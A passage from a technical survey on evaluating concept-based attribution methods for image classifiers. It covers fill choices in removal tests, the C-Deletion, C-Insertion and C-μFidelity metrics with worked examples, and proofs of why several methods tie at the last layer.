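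For some of the pairs, it is also unclear what "removing the concept" means. A golf ball that isn't spherical is no longer a normal golf ball, and a leopard with "feline" removed is hardly a leopard. Other pairs, such as asparagus with stone walls and tattoos with zebras, usually leave nothing to remove. These pairs may help explain why most changes in importance were close to zero (mean 0.031, standard deviation 0.065). A mix of drastic and empty edits can produce a good rank correlation without showing that the method distinguishes between concepts of moderate importance.

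Like OCCAM's test, this test removes concepts one at a time, so it can't measure the size of an SDC. It shows how the classifier would respond to a plausible photograph without the concept, which is closer than a grey hole to what most people mean by removal. Canizales and colleagues had tested much the same thing with edited photographs, most of which kept the original class.

Artificial images allow a cleaner answer. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a synthetic dataset of birds in which researchers can remove a single part, such as a beak or a wing, without having to guess what was behind it. However, the results apply to networks trained on these birds and may not carry over to photographs.

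### Does the ranking of methods survive a change of fill?

Blücher and colleagues tested this with heatmap methods rather than concept methods. They averaged each heatmap over image segments, removed the segments in order, and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. Three of the methods were saliency, which uses the size of the gradient, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image emerges from a blank one, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network. In the paper's opening example, the order of these methods, best first, depends on both the fill and the direction of removal:

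| Order of removal | Pieces of other training images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Least important first | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Changing only what fills the removed region moves integrated gradients from first place to last in the top row and from last place to first in the bottom row.

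Blücher and colleagues also varied one choice at a time and measured how much probability the original class kept under random removal, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability typically varied by 0.188 with the fill, 0.074 with the number of segments, 0.055 with the network and 0.037 with the shape of the segments. The fill therefore had more than twice the effect of any other choice on how quickly the probability fell.

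A larger test on 100 ImageNet images used 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four numbers of segments and two networks. Removing the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. These totals reflect all three choices, not just the fill, and the number of segments predicted the ranking at least as well as the fill did. The small sample may also explain some swaps between closely matched methods. Rankings vary between images even with a single fill. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), the highest agreement between images was 0.48 on a scale where values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable.

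The two directions correspond to the concept tests. Removing the most important segments first is the removal test used for SDC. Removing the least important first leaves the top segments until last, so it produces the same pictures as the addition test in reverse order, provided that no pixel belongs to two concepts. This makes it possible to see how the fill limits each test. Let R be the area under the removal curve for a random order. A perfect ranking can improve on random by at most

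R in the removal test, and 1 − R in the addition test

With a harsh fill, R might be 0.2. Any order then destroys the prediction quickly, so a good ranking can do only slightly better than others in the removal test. With a gentle fill, R might be 0.7, and the addition test has the smaller margin, 0.3. The addition test therefore separates methods best with the fills that disturb the classifier most. The measured spread between methods followed this pattern, with a correlation with R of 0.88 in the removal test and −0.92 in the addition test.

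Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve. R cancels out, and with this combined score the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, which disagreed mainly about neighbouring and low-ranked methods. This stability doesn't prove that the top-ranked method is the most faithful. Researchers could easily compute the combined score for concepts if they ran both tests with the same fill.

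The study also shows how much a method's score rises when its ranking and its test use the same fill, as they did for SSCCD's own concepts but not for ACE's. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several fills and tested them all with classical inpainting. The combined score was 0.47 when the fills matched and 0.40 in the worst mismatch, while LRP, which uses no fill, scored 0.35. Matching the fills raised the score by up to 0.07. Shapley values scored higher than LRP even in the worst mismatch, but a difference of that size could change the order of methods with closer scores.

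Choosing the fill before seeing the results would at least prevent researchers from picking one that favours their method. *MambaLIFT* (2026) does this for heatmaps. It fixes the average colour as its main fill in advance, then repeats the test with blurred pixels on the same heatmaps. A concept paper could do the same by keeping its concepts and their order fixed and running the classifier again with a second fill.

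## How do concept-editing curves compare attribution methods?

Researchers can remove concepts from the network's activations, which avoids filling image regions. They write an image's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, set some of the coefficients to zero, and run the rest of the network on the result. A concept-editing curve plots the class score as concepts are removed in order of importance. When two attribution methods rank the same concepts in the same network, any difference between their curves comes from the rankings.

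### Editing coefficients instead of pixels

In the earlier notation, V is the concept dictionary, u holds one image's concept coefficients, and g is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The class score that the network computes from the concepts is

y = g(uVᵀ)

Suppose a van's activations consist of 2 units of "tyre", 1 of "logo" and 1 of "window". Removing "tyre" changes u from (2, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), and g then runs on the sum of one logo vector and one window vector. This edit needs no outline, no rule for overlapping segments and no generated content. It is also fast, because each step runs only the last part of the network.

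Zero is still a choice of replacement value. A coefficient of zero means that the concept is absent in non-negative factorisation, but with principal components zero lies in the middle of the range and need not mean absence.

The sum uVᵀ also leaves out whatever the dictionary doesn't capture, so a curve that starts from this sum starts at the score of the reconstruction, which may differ from the score of the photograph. The curve also measures only the effect of editing activations, and editing the photograph can give a different result, as Canizales and colleagues found.

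### Two curves and a correlation

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT in this way and trace the idea to *RISE*, a 2018 paper by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko that evaluated heatmaps by adding and removing pixels. In their later framework paper, which recast concept extraction as matrix factorisation, Fel and colleagues named the concept versions C-Deletion and C-Insertion. They also added C-μFidelity, adapted from a 2020 heatmap metric by Bhatt, Weller and Moura.

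For C-Deletion, sort the k concepts from most to least important, and let D(m) be the class score after setting the first m coefficients to zero. The metric is the area under this curve. Joining the points with straight lines and scaling the horizontal axis to run from 0 to 1 gives

C-Deletion = (1/k) · Σ ½[D(m − 1) + D(m)], for m = 1 to k

This is the curve's average height. A good ranking removes the strongest evidence early, so lower is better. C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts in the same order. With I(m) as the score after restoring the first m,

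C-Insertion = (1/k) · Σ ½[I(m − 1) + I(m)], for m = 1 to k

and higher is better.

Both areas depend only on the order of the concepts. C-μFidelity also tests the sizes of the importance scores. Draw many random sets S, each with m concepts, and compare two numbers for every set. The first is the sum of the importance scores φᵢ of its members, and the second is the drop in the class score when all of their coefficients become zero:

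C-μFidelity = ρ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , g(uVᵀ) − g(u₋ₛVᵀ) )

Here u₋ₛ is u with the coefficients in S set to zero, and ρ is the Pearson correlation over the sets. A value of 1 means the drop is an exact linear function of the summed scores. CONE-SHAP used a similar correlation for image regions but tested one concept at a time.

### Six ways to score a concept

Any attribution method for pixels also works for concepts if its input is the concept coefficients instead of the pixels. Fel and colleagues give formulas for nine methods, and six of them cover the main ideas.

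Gradient, also known as saliency, asks how much the class score would change per extra unit of the concept:

φᵢ = ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ

By the chain rule, this equals ∇g · vᵢ, where vᵢ is the concept's vector. It is the same derivative that TCAV uses. Gradient ignores how much of the concept the image contains. Gradient-Input corrects this by multiplying by the coefficient:

φᵢ = uᵢ · ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ

Both methods look at the network only at the actual coefficients. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient while all the coefficients grow together from zero to their actual values:

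φᵢ = uᵢ · ∫ gᵢ(αu) dα, for α from 0 to 1

where gᵢ(αu) is the derivative with respect to coefficient i, taken when every coefficient is at a fraction α of its actual value. Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points.

Occlusion needs no gradient. It removes one concept and records the drop:

φᵢ = g(uVᵀ) − g(u₋ᵢVᵀ)

The last two methods change many concepts at once. They multiply each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, so that each concept appears at a random strength. Let M be the list of these numbers and u ⊙ M the weakened coefficients. RISE, the heatmap method from the 2018 paper, takes the average class score over the cases where concept i is at full strength:

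φᵢ = E[ g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ) | Mᵢ = 1 ]

The total Sobol index measures how much the class score fluctuates because of concept i. Fix the strengths of all the other concepts, vary only Mᵢ, and compute the variance of the score. Then average this variance over many settings of the other concepts and divide by the variance of the score when everything varies:

φᵢ = E[ Var( g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ) | M₋ᵢ ) ] / Var( g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ) )

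where M₋ᵢ is the list of strengths for every concept except i. Because the other concepts take many different strengths, the index includes effects that occur only in combination with them. Fel and colleagues chose it for CRAFT because gradients in large networks are noisy, and because they expect the noise to get worse the further the layer is from the output.

The remaining three methods are variations on these. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the coefficients, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. HSIC randomly switches concepts on and off and measures the statistical dependence between a concept's presence and the score.

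### A van with four concepts

The simplest case is a classifier whose last step is a weighted sum. Suppose it recognises police vans from four concepts, with these invented values and no added constant:

| Concept | Coefficient | Weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| tyre | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| logo | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| window | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| trees | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The concepts' contributions sum to a logit of 3 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 5. Gradient scores each concept by its weight, so it ranks the logo first. Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion all return the contributions and rank the tyres first. RISE gives 4, 3.5, 3 and 2, which ranks the concepts in the same order as their contributions.

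| Test and ranking | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, by contribution | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Removal, by weight | 5 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Insertion, by contribution | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4.125 |
| Insertion, by weight | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3.875 |

In the first row, the four strips under the curve have areas of 3.5, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3.5. Dividing by 4 gives 0.875. The ranking by contribution scores best on both tests. The logo has a larger effect per unit, but this image contains twice as much tyre as logo, so removing the tyres first has a larger total effect.

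The two areas in each ranking add up to 5 because, in a weighted sum, the contributions of the removed and remaining concepts always add up to the whole logit. For example, after one step by contribution, removal leaves 2 and insertion has restored 3. At a linear last layer, C-Insertion therefore adds no information to C-Deletion, and the method that does best on one test must also do best on the other.

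Sobol indices measure variance, so they can't be negative. Their values for the four concepts are 0.60, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.07. The window and the trees tie, although the window supports "police van" and the trees count against it. If the trees are ranked before the window, the removal curve runs 5, 2, 0, 1, 0 and its area is 1.375, which is worse than Gradient's. C-Deletion and C-Insertion give better scores to rankings that put negative concepts last, but Sobol indices don't show which concepts are negative.

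C-μFidelity also distinguishes the rankings. Across the six pairs of concepts that can be removed, the resulting drops correlate perfectly with the summed contributions but only at 0.91 with the summed weights. The correlation also detects errors that don't affect either curve. For example, scores of 100, 2, 1 and −1 put the concepts in the right order and get the best possible areas, but they greatly exaggerate the tyres' importance, and their correlation over the six pairs is 0.70.

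### Which end does insertion start from?

The main text of Fel and colleagues' framework paper describes C-Insertion as adding concepts in increasing order of importance. Taken literally, this means starting with the trees and finishing with the tyres. The logits are then 0, −1, 0, 2, 5, which are the removal logits in reverse, and the area is again 0.875. Ranking by weight gives 1.125, so treating a higher area as better would favour the worse ranking.

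The procedure in the paper's appendix inserts the highest-scoring concept first, which fits the statement in the results that higher C-Insertion is better. The wording in the main text is therefore probably a mistake, but a replication that followed it could reverse the ranking of the methods.

The Visual-TCAV evaluation defines insertion as deletion run backwards, so the two curves pass through the same edited activations and contain the same numbers. Good results on both are therefore one piece of evidence, unlike in the usual version, where the two tests can disagree at any layer before the last.

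### Evidence that the network has twice

Differences between the methods become larger when g is not a weighted sum, as at earlier layers. Suppose the van's logo and its lettering provide the same evidence, and the network needs only one of them:

y = 5 · min(logo + lettering, 1) + window

All three coefficients are 1, so the score is 6. Removing only the logo or only the lettering changes nothing because the other remains.

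| Method | Logo | Lettering | Window | C-Deletion | C-Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Gradient-Input, Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| RISE | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.17 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| Sobol indices | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

The first three methods assign no importance to the logo or the lettering because they test only small changes or single removals, with the other concept still in place. They rank the window first, and removing the concepts in that order gives scores of 6, 5, 5 and 0. The other three methods also test the logo when the lettering is weak, so they rank the logo and the lettering above the window, which gives scores of 6, 6, 1 and 0.

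This example favours methods that change several concepts together, while the negative concept in the previous example put Sobol indices at a disadvantage. Which method produces the best curve therefore depends on how the network combines its evidence.

### Sobol indices against TCAV

Fel and colleagues compared two ways of ranking CRAFT's concepts, by Sobol index and by TCAV score. They tested a ResNet50V2 on 100,000 randomly drawn ImageNet images for each of five random seeds and recorded the logit of the predicted class. With the Sobol ranking, the logit fell faster when they removed the top concepts and rose faster when they rebuilt the activations from the top concepts.

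The result also held when principal component analysis and two other decompositions replaced non-negative factorisation, so Sobol's advantage is unlikely to come from one particular dictionary. Sampling error is not a serious concern either, with so many images.

However, some of the advantage was predictable. TCAV ignores the size of the derivative, so it can rank a concept highly even when removing it has little effect. The test also resembles the way Sobol indices are computed, since it sets coefficients to zero and the indices come from shrinking them towards zero.

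The comparison also doesn't show whether Sobol indices are better than other measures of size. Occlusion and Gradient-Input take less computation and would have been stronger baselines than TCAV.

### Eight methods at four depths

In the framework paper, Fel and colleagues used non-negative factorisation to extract concepts from the outputs of four successive blocks of a ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes. They ranked the concepts with eight attribution methods and computed all three metrics at each block. Averaged over the methods, the metrics tended to improve towards the end of the network.

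They conclude that concept explanations are best made at the last layer before the class scores. The trend also has a simpler explanation, which is that a later cut leaves less of the network in g and brings g closer to a weighted sum, which all these methods handle more easily. The dictionary also changes from block to block, so comparing scores across depths means comparing different concepts too. Better scores at the last layer show that importance is easier to estimate there, not that its concepts are more useful. An explanation of how the network detects texture would have to use an earlier layer.

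Fel and colleagues prove that four of the eight methods tie for the best possible score at the last layer, so it is also a poor place to choose between methods. Earlier blocks separate the methods better, even though every method scores worse there. For the rest of the paper, they used Integrated Gradients at the last layer, where the three other tied methods would have scored as well.

These formulas score concepts for one image at a time, whereas CRAFT ranks them for a whole class. For lemons, Fel and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A class-wide ranking would put the peel first for every image, which is wrong for the other 10%. A less common concept was a pile of round yellow objects, and the network correctly classified only 40% of the images in which that concept was the most important. Those images would barely affect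 a curve averaged over the class, although they are the ones where an explanation would be most useful.

### Rankings of thousands of concepts

These tests are small because their dictionaries hold only 25 concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran concept deletion on FaCT, whose sparse autoencoders hold 8,192 or 16,384 concepts shared across all classes. Unlike in the other methods, FaCT's concepts are part of the classifier. The network computes its logits only from the reconstructed activations, so a curve starts at the network's actual output for the photograph, with no gap caused by reconstruction.

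The layers after the autoencoder are of a special type known as B-cos. For any given input they act like a matrix, though the matrix depends on the input. The logit of class c is therefore an exact sum over the K concepts:

logit of c = Σ (contribution of concept j to c), for j = 1 to K

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ranked the concepts separately by these contributions, by Gradient and by Sobol index. They recorded the logit of the top class and, because all classes share the concepts, the accuracy over all classes. Ranking by these contributions gave the steepest drops on both measures, by the widest margin at earlier layers.

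An exact sum does not guarantee this result, because removing a concept changes the matrix as well as the sum. The logit may therefore fall by more or less than the concept's contribution. This makes the curves a real test of the contributions, except where the network is nearly linear.

Large numbers of concepts are a particular problem for Sobol indices. The estimator that Fel and colleagues used for their smaller dictionaries, with 32 random settings, needs 32 × (k + 1) runs of g per image in its basic form. That is 832 runs for 25 concepts and 524,320 for 16,384 concepts. Gradient needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of concepts.

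A researcher can skip concepts that are absent from an image, because their index is zero. In the last block of the ResNet-50 version of FaCT, each position has at most 16 active concepts. A standard image gives 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so at most 784 concepts can be active, and the count falls to 25,120 runs. Earlier blocks have too many positions for this limit to help. Using fewer random settings saves time but makes each index noisier, and with hundreds of concepts sharing the variance, many of the true indices will be tiny. A weak Sobol curve at this scale may therefore be due to too few samples rather than to the index measuring the wrong thing.

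FaCT's always-on concepts are a further complication. During training, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues saw some that were active in more than 60% of the data points. They suggest that the autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest few concepts at each position, may keep selecting the same ones. They also suggest that some concepts may come to represent the average activation because the autoencoder has no constant term. Among training runs that performed about equally well, they chose the one with fewer always-on concepts or fewer that never became active.

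If a concept represents the average, removing it damages predictions for every class, as deleting a constant from the network would. Any method that ranks it first gets a steep curve without having identified evidence for a particular class. The team's repeat of the test is therefore more informative. It kept the concepts that always contribute in place, and the team's own measure still came first.

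### The same ranking method with different dictionaries

Bhusal and colleagues used concept-editing curves to compare concept dictionaries rather than attribution methods. They ranked concepts by Sobol index throughout and tested dictionaries of 25 concepts each from ICE, CRAFT and their own method, FACE. The test images, all of which the network had classified correctly, included 10,000 from ten ImageNet classes and 4,000 from CelebA, a collection of portraits that the team sorted into four classes, such as grey hair or wearing a hat.

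They plotted accuracy rather than a logit. Their C-Del is the area over the removal curve, so higher is better, which is the opposite of Fel and colleagues' convention. C-Ins is higher for better dictionaries too. A third measure, C-Gini, is high when a few concepts have nearly all the importance. These are the averages over five runs for a ResNet-34:

| Dictionary | ImageNet C-Ins | ImageNet C-Del | ImageNet C-Gini | CelebA C-Ins | CelebA C-Del | CelebA C-Gini |
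|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 0.662 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.901 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.971 | 0.635 | 0.928 |

FACE leads in every column, and also on the third dataset and second network tested. On ImageNet, its lead over CRAFT is much larger for removal (0.139) than for insertion (0.037).

C-Del and C-Gini rank the dictionaries in the same order in all six combinations of dataset and network. If one or two concepts hold most of the importance, removing them first will destroy the prediction early. FACE may have found concepts closer to the ones the network uses, or it may have packed the same evidence into fewer concepts, and C-Del rewards both. The same ambiguity arose when a method assigned a whole dog to one image region.

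Bhusal and colleagues attribute the lower C-Del values for CelebA to its small number of classes, which is probably a better explanation than the quality of the concepts. When every coefficient is zero, the last layer receives the same input for every image, so it predicts the same class each time. If CelebA's four classes are equally common, that prediction is right for 25% of images. On ImageNet, accuracy can fall to zero because the fixed prediction is probably not one of the ten test classes. A removal curve that dropped straight to these levels would have a C-Del of about 1 on ImageNet but only about 0.75 on CelebA, which puts FACE's 0.635 on CelebA fairly close to the practical limit.

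The team also varied how strongly FACE penalizes changed predictions. A small penalty improved both metrics on ImageNet, but a very large one made both much worse, so matching the original predictions more strictly does not always improve the curves.

### Why published values cannot be pooled

The studies share the names of their metrics but differ in nearly everything that determines the values.

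| Study | Vertical axis | Dictionary | What the study compares | Better removal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, CRAFT | logit | one per class | two importance scores | lower curve |
| Fel and colleagues, framework | class score | one per class | eight attribution methods | lower area |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | logit and accuracy | shared by all classes | contributions, Gradient, Sobol | steeper drop |
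| Bhusal and colleagues | accuracy | one per class | three dictionaries | higher area |

The areas over and under an accuracy curve sum to 1, so an area of 0.891 over the curve means 0.109 under it. Converting between logit and accuracy areas is harder because it requires the rival classes' scores. In the example with four concepts, suppose the strongest rival class has a fixed logit of 1. Whether concepts are ranked by contribution or by weight, the classifier is right at the start and after one removal, and wrong afterwards. Both rankings therefore have an accuracy area of 0.375, although their logit areas differ. If the rival's logit is 2.5 instead, the classifier fails after one removal by contribution but only after two by weight, and the accuracy areas are 0.125 and 0.375.

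Logits also have no common scale. If a network's last layer has no constant term, doubling all its weights leaves the predicted classes unchanged but doubles the C-Deletion of every ranking. Comparing raw logit areas between two networks may therefore measure only how large their logits are.

The number of concepts affects the result even for accuracy. If removing one concept always makes the classifier fail, and the points are joined by straight lines, the area over the curve is 0.90 for a dictionary of 5 concepts and 0.98 for one of 25, because each step takes up less of the axis. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, both scores improved sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off. The larger dictionaries may be better, but some of that improvement could come from the shorter steps.

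A poor reconstruction can also distort the comparison. If a dictionary's reconstruction lowers accuracy to 40%, as CRAFT's did for trains, the area over the removal curve starts with a gap of 0.6 before any concept is removed. Breaking predictions therefore improves a dictionary's C-Del score but worsens its C-Ins score. FACE preserved all the predictions in the team's reconstruction test, so its lead in C-Del doesn't come from this effect, and its advantage over CRAFT may be understated.

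Within one network and one dictionary, an area can be easier to interpret when compared with the areas for a random order and the best order. For the van with four concepts, a random order gives an average area of 2.5, and the best order gives 0.875. Gradient's area is 1.125, an improvement of 1.375 over the random average out of a possible 1.625, or 85%. Doubling the logits would not change this percentage. At earlier layers no formula gives the best order, but with ten concepts a computer can find it by running g on all 1,024 subsets.

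## Why do several attribution methods tie for the best score at the last layer?

At the last layer, the class logit is a sum with one term per concept, so the best order puts the concepts with the largest terms first and can be found without a search. Four attribution methods rank the concepts in exactly this order, so they tie for the best score. Fel and colleagues prove this in their framework paper, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats both of their theorems unchanged.

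### One term per concept

"Last layer" here means the activations that enter the network's final linear step. Let W be the weights of the class and b the constant. Running that step on the reconstructed activations gives

y = uVᵀW + b = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ + b, where cᵢ = uᵢ · vᵢᵀW

The number vᵢᵀW is the concept's weight, and cᵢ is its contribution. Setting uᵢ to zero removes cᵢ from the sum without changing the other terms, so the logit drops by cᵢ no matter when the test removes the concept. MCD's importance scores use the same kind of sum.

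### Swapping two neighbours

If a removal test takes out a concept with contribution p just before one with a larger contribution q, swapping the two lowers the value between the two removals by q − p. The other values don't change, because both orders have removed the same concepts at every other step. The changed value has a weight of 1/k in the area, so C-Deletion improves by (q − p)/k. Repeating such swaps sorts the concepts from largest to smallest contribution. Every swap improves the score, so no order beats the sorted one. In the insertion test, the same swap raises the value between the two steps by q − p.

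In the earlier example of a van with four concepts, the tyres contribute 3 and the logo 2. Removing the logo first changes only the value after one removal, from 2 to 3. This raises the area from 0.875 to 1.125.

The areas also have a simple formula. If c₍ⱼ₎ is the contribution of the concept in place j,

C-Deletion = y − (1/k) · Σ (k − j + ½) · c₍ⱼ₎

C-Insertion = b + (1/k) · Σ (k − j + ½) · c₍ⱼ₎

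for j = 1 to k. The sum is the same in both, so the two areas always add up to y + b. This holds at every step as well. After m steps, each contribution is either still in the removal test's logit or already in the insertion test's, and b is in both:

D(m) + I(m) = y + b

This is why C-Insertion added no information in the van example. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that insertion adds nothing to deletion for any function without interactions. They measure the area between each curve and the straight line joining its ends, which is also the average curve for a random order. For the van, this area is 1.625 for both the best removal curve, which lies below the line, and the best insertion curve, which lies above it.

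### The matroid proof

Fel and colleagues reach the same result through matroids. A matroid is a family of sets with two main properties: every subset of a member is also a member, and a smaller member can always gain an element from a larger one and remain a member. In such a family, a greedy procedure that always takes the heaviest remaining element finds the set with the greatest total weight.

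The sets of at most n concepts form a matroid, so a greedy procedure with the contributions as weights finds the n concepts that give the highest logit. The set it finds for n + 1 contains the set for n, so a single order makes the insertion curve as high as possible at every point. For removal, the same argument with the signs reversed gives an order that leaves the concepts with the smallest total contribution at every step.

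This is more complicated than it needs to be, because no n numbers from a list can have a larger sum than the n largest. The published proof also adds b to every concept's weight, so it counts b once for each of the n concepts. This doesn't affect the result, because the proof compares only sets of the same size.

### What each method computes there

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, which reduces most of the methods to short formulas:

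| Method | Score at the last layer | Sorts by contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | vᵢᵀW | no |
| VarGrad | 0 | no |
| Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | cᵢ | yes |
| RISE | b + ½(c₁ + … + cₖ) + ½cᵢ | yes |
| Sobol indices | cᵢ² / (c₁² + … + cₖ²) | always, if no contribution is negative |

In RISE, concept i appears at full strength, while the other concepts appear at half strength on average. Only the term ½cᵢ in its formula differs between concepts, so the exact average ranks them by their contributions. With a limited number of random samples, RISE can misplace two concepts whose contributions are close.

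Fel and colleagues give no formula for Sobol indices or HSIC. The formula in the table follows from the definition because the random strengths all have the same variance. Squaring removes the sign, which is why the window and the trees tied in the van example. With non-negative factorisation, a concept can still contribute negatively, as the trees do, because the class weights W can be negative.

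At this layer, Gradient ranks the concepts in the same order for every image, so it may rank a concept first even if the image doesn't contain it. SmoothGrad gives the same result because the gradient it averages is constant. TCAV does even worse. Its derivative is also the same for every image, so a concept's TCAV score is 1 if its weight is positive and 0 otherwise. This may explain part of TCAV's weak result against Sobol indices in the CRAFT paper. According to the framework paper, CRAFT extracts its concepts after the network's final averaging step, which in a ResNet leaves only the linear step. If Fel and colleagues ran the comparison there, TCAV could only sort the concepts into two groups.

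VarGrad takes the variance of a constant, which is zero, so it gives every concept the same score and doesn't rank them. It still satisfies the theorem's general condition, that cᵢ ≥ cⱼ implies φᵢ ≥ φⱼ, because equal scores always do. But the resulting area depends on how the code breaks ties. The condition should be that cᵢ > cⱼ implies φᵢ > φⱼ. Then only concepts with equal contributions can tie, and their order doesn't affect the area.

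The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients is ½cᵢ rather than cᵢ, which looks like a slip. The method averages the gradient at αu over α from 0 to 1. For a linear function, that gradient is vᵢᵀW at every α, so the average is also vᵢᵀW, and multiplying it by uᵢ gives cᵢ. The published derivation instead differentiates αu with respect to u, which adds a factor of α that integrates to ½.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, provides a way to check this. Its completeness property requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, which here is the state with every concept removed. The van's logit falls from 5 to 0, and its contributions add up to 5, as required, while their halves add up to 2.5. The slip doesn't affect the theorems, because halving every score changes neither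 the order nor a correlation.

### Why C-μFidelity equals 1

Removing a set S of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions cᵢ. For the three methods that return cᵢ, the summed importance of S equals this drop. C-μFidelity is the correlation between the two quantities over many sets, so all three methods score 1.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved the equivalent result for input features. On a linear model, Gradient-Input and Occlusion give identical scores, and the scores of any set of features add up to the drop in the model's output when that set is removed.

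RISE gets a correlation of 1 only because C-μFidelity compares sets with the same number of concepts. RISE's summed scores equal half the drop plus a constant for each concept removed. For sets of the same size, these constants add up to the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation. If the test mixed sets of different sizes, RISE would no longer tie with the other methods. Over all 16 subsets of the van's four concepts, its correlation is 0.80.

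A perfect correlation requires more than the best areas do, because the scores must increase linearly with the contributions. For contributions of 3, 2 and 1, Sobol indices give the right order and the best areas, but their correlation over pairs of concepts is 0.99 rather than 1.

### Where the theorems stop applying

The theorems concern the logit of one class, while accuracy also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose white bodywork adds 4 to the logits of both "police van" and "ambulance", the logo adds 3 to "police van" only, and the window adds 1 to "police van" and 2 to "ambulance". "Police van" then leads 8 to 6. The bodywork contributes most to the "police van" logit, so it ranks first, but "police van" still leads 4 to 2 after it is removed. Removing the logo instead puts "ambulance" ahead 6 to 5, so the logo should be removed first to lower accuracy fastest. *Decompose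 the model* (2024), for example, computes C-Deletion and C-Insertion from accuracy, so the optimality result does not apply to its scores.

Part of the result also holds for probabilities. Hama and colleagues use the same swap to prove that sorting by contribution maximises the insertion area for any strictly increasing function of a sum. (The last inequality in their printed proof points the wrong way, but the argument is sound.) This covers a two-class model that converts a single logit into a probability. However, the removal and insertion curves no longer mirror each other. If the van's logit went through the logistic function, their values would add up to 1.49 at the start and 1.83 after one step. With 1,000 classes, sorting by contribution may not give the best order, because removing a concept also changes the 999 other logits.

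The dictionary is fixed, so the best score for a poor dictionary may still be poor. The theorems also describe the logit of the reconstruction, so a ranking can be optimal without accounting for evidence that the dictionary misses.

The tie also depends on setting removed coefficients to zero. Suppose the test resets them to their class average instead, and that the average van has 1.8 units of tyre and 0.1 of logo. Resetting the tyres then lowers the class score by (2 − 1.8) × 1.5 = 0.3, while resetting the logo lowers it by (1 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.8. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients stay optimal if they use the same averages as their baseline. Gradient-Input has no baseline to change, so it still ranks the tyres first.

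The guarantee also requires ranking the concepts separately for each image. If a whole class shares one ranking, the area formula shows that ordering concepts by their average contribution over the class is best for the average logit curve. That ranking can still be wrong for individual images, as a peel-first ranking was for 10% of the lemons.

At earlier layers, concepts can interact, and there may be no order that is best on both tests. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three variables in which sorting by Shapley value misses the largest insertion area. With the van's concepts and one choice of their numbers, it becomes

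y = 3 · logo + 2 · lettering + window − 1.5 · logo · lettering

where all three coefficients are 1. The logo and the lettering partly repeat each other's evidence. The four methods that tied at the last layer now disagree:

| Order | Methods that give it | C-Deletion | C-Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| logo, lettering, window | Integrated Gradients, RISE | 2.08 | 2.92 |
| logo, window, lettering | Gradient-Input, Occlusion | 2.42 | 3.08 |

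The first order is the best possible for removal, because the lettering is worth 2 once the logo is gone and should go next. The second is the best possible for insertion, because the lettering adds only 0.5 once the logo is present and should come after the window.

### Right answers or a shared definition?

One can read the tie as evidence that the methods work. They start from different ideas, but at the last layer they all give the contribution or a score that increases with it, and it is hard to see what else a concept's importance for a sum could be. The proof also compares them with every possible order, not just with the other methods someone chose to test. On this reading, the last layer is a simple case with a known answer, which Gradient gets wrong.

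The opposite reading is that the test and the tied methods define importance the same way. C-Deletion treats a concept as important if setting its coefficient to zero lowers the logit, and Occlusion computes that drop directly. Gradient instead measures how much one more unit of the concept would raise the logit. For the van, the logo correctly ranks first by that measure. If a test added one unit of each concept in ranked order, Gradient would get the best area and the four tied methods would score worse.

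Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe a duality between definitions and evaluations of explanations. Any metric defines an explanation, the one that scores best on it, and any explanation method defines a metric on which it scores best, such as closeness to its own output. One metric in their experiments on film reviews was the rank correlation between a word's score and the effect of removing that word. Occlusion scored 1 by construction, and the next best method, LIME, scored 0.527. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, warn that flaws in the logic of such evaluations lead to unfair comparisons.

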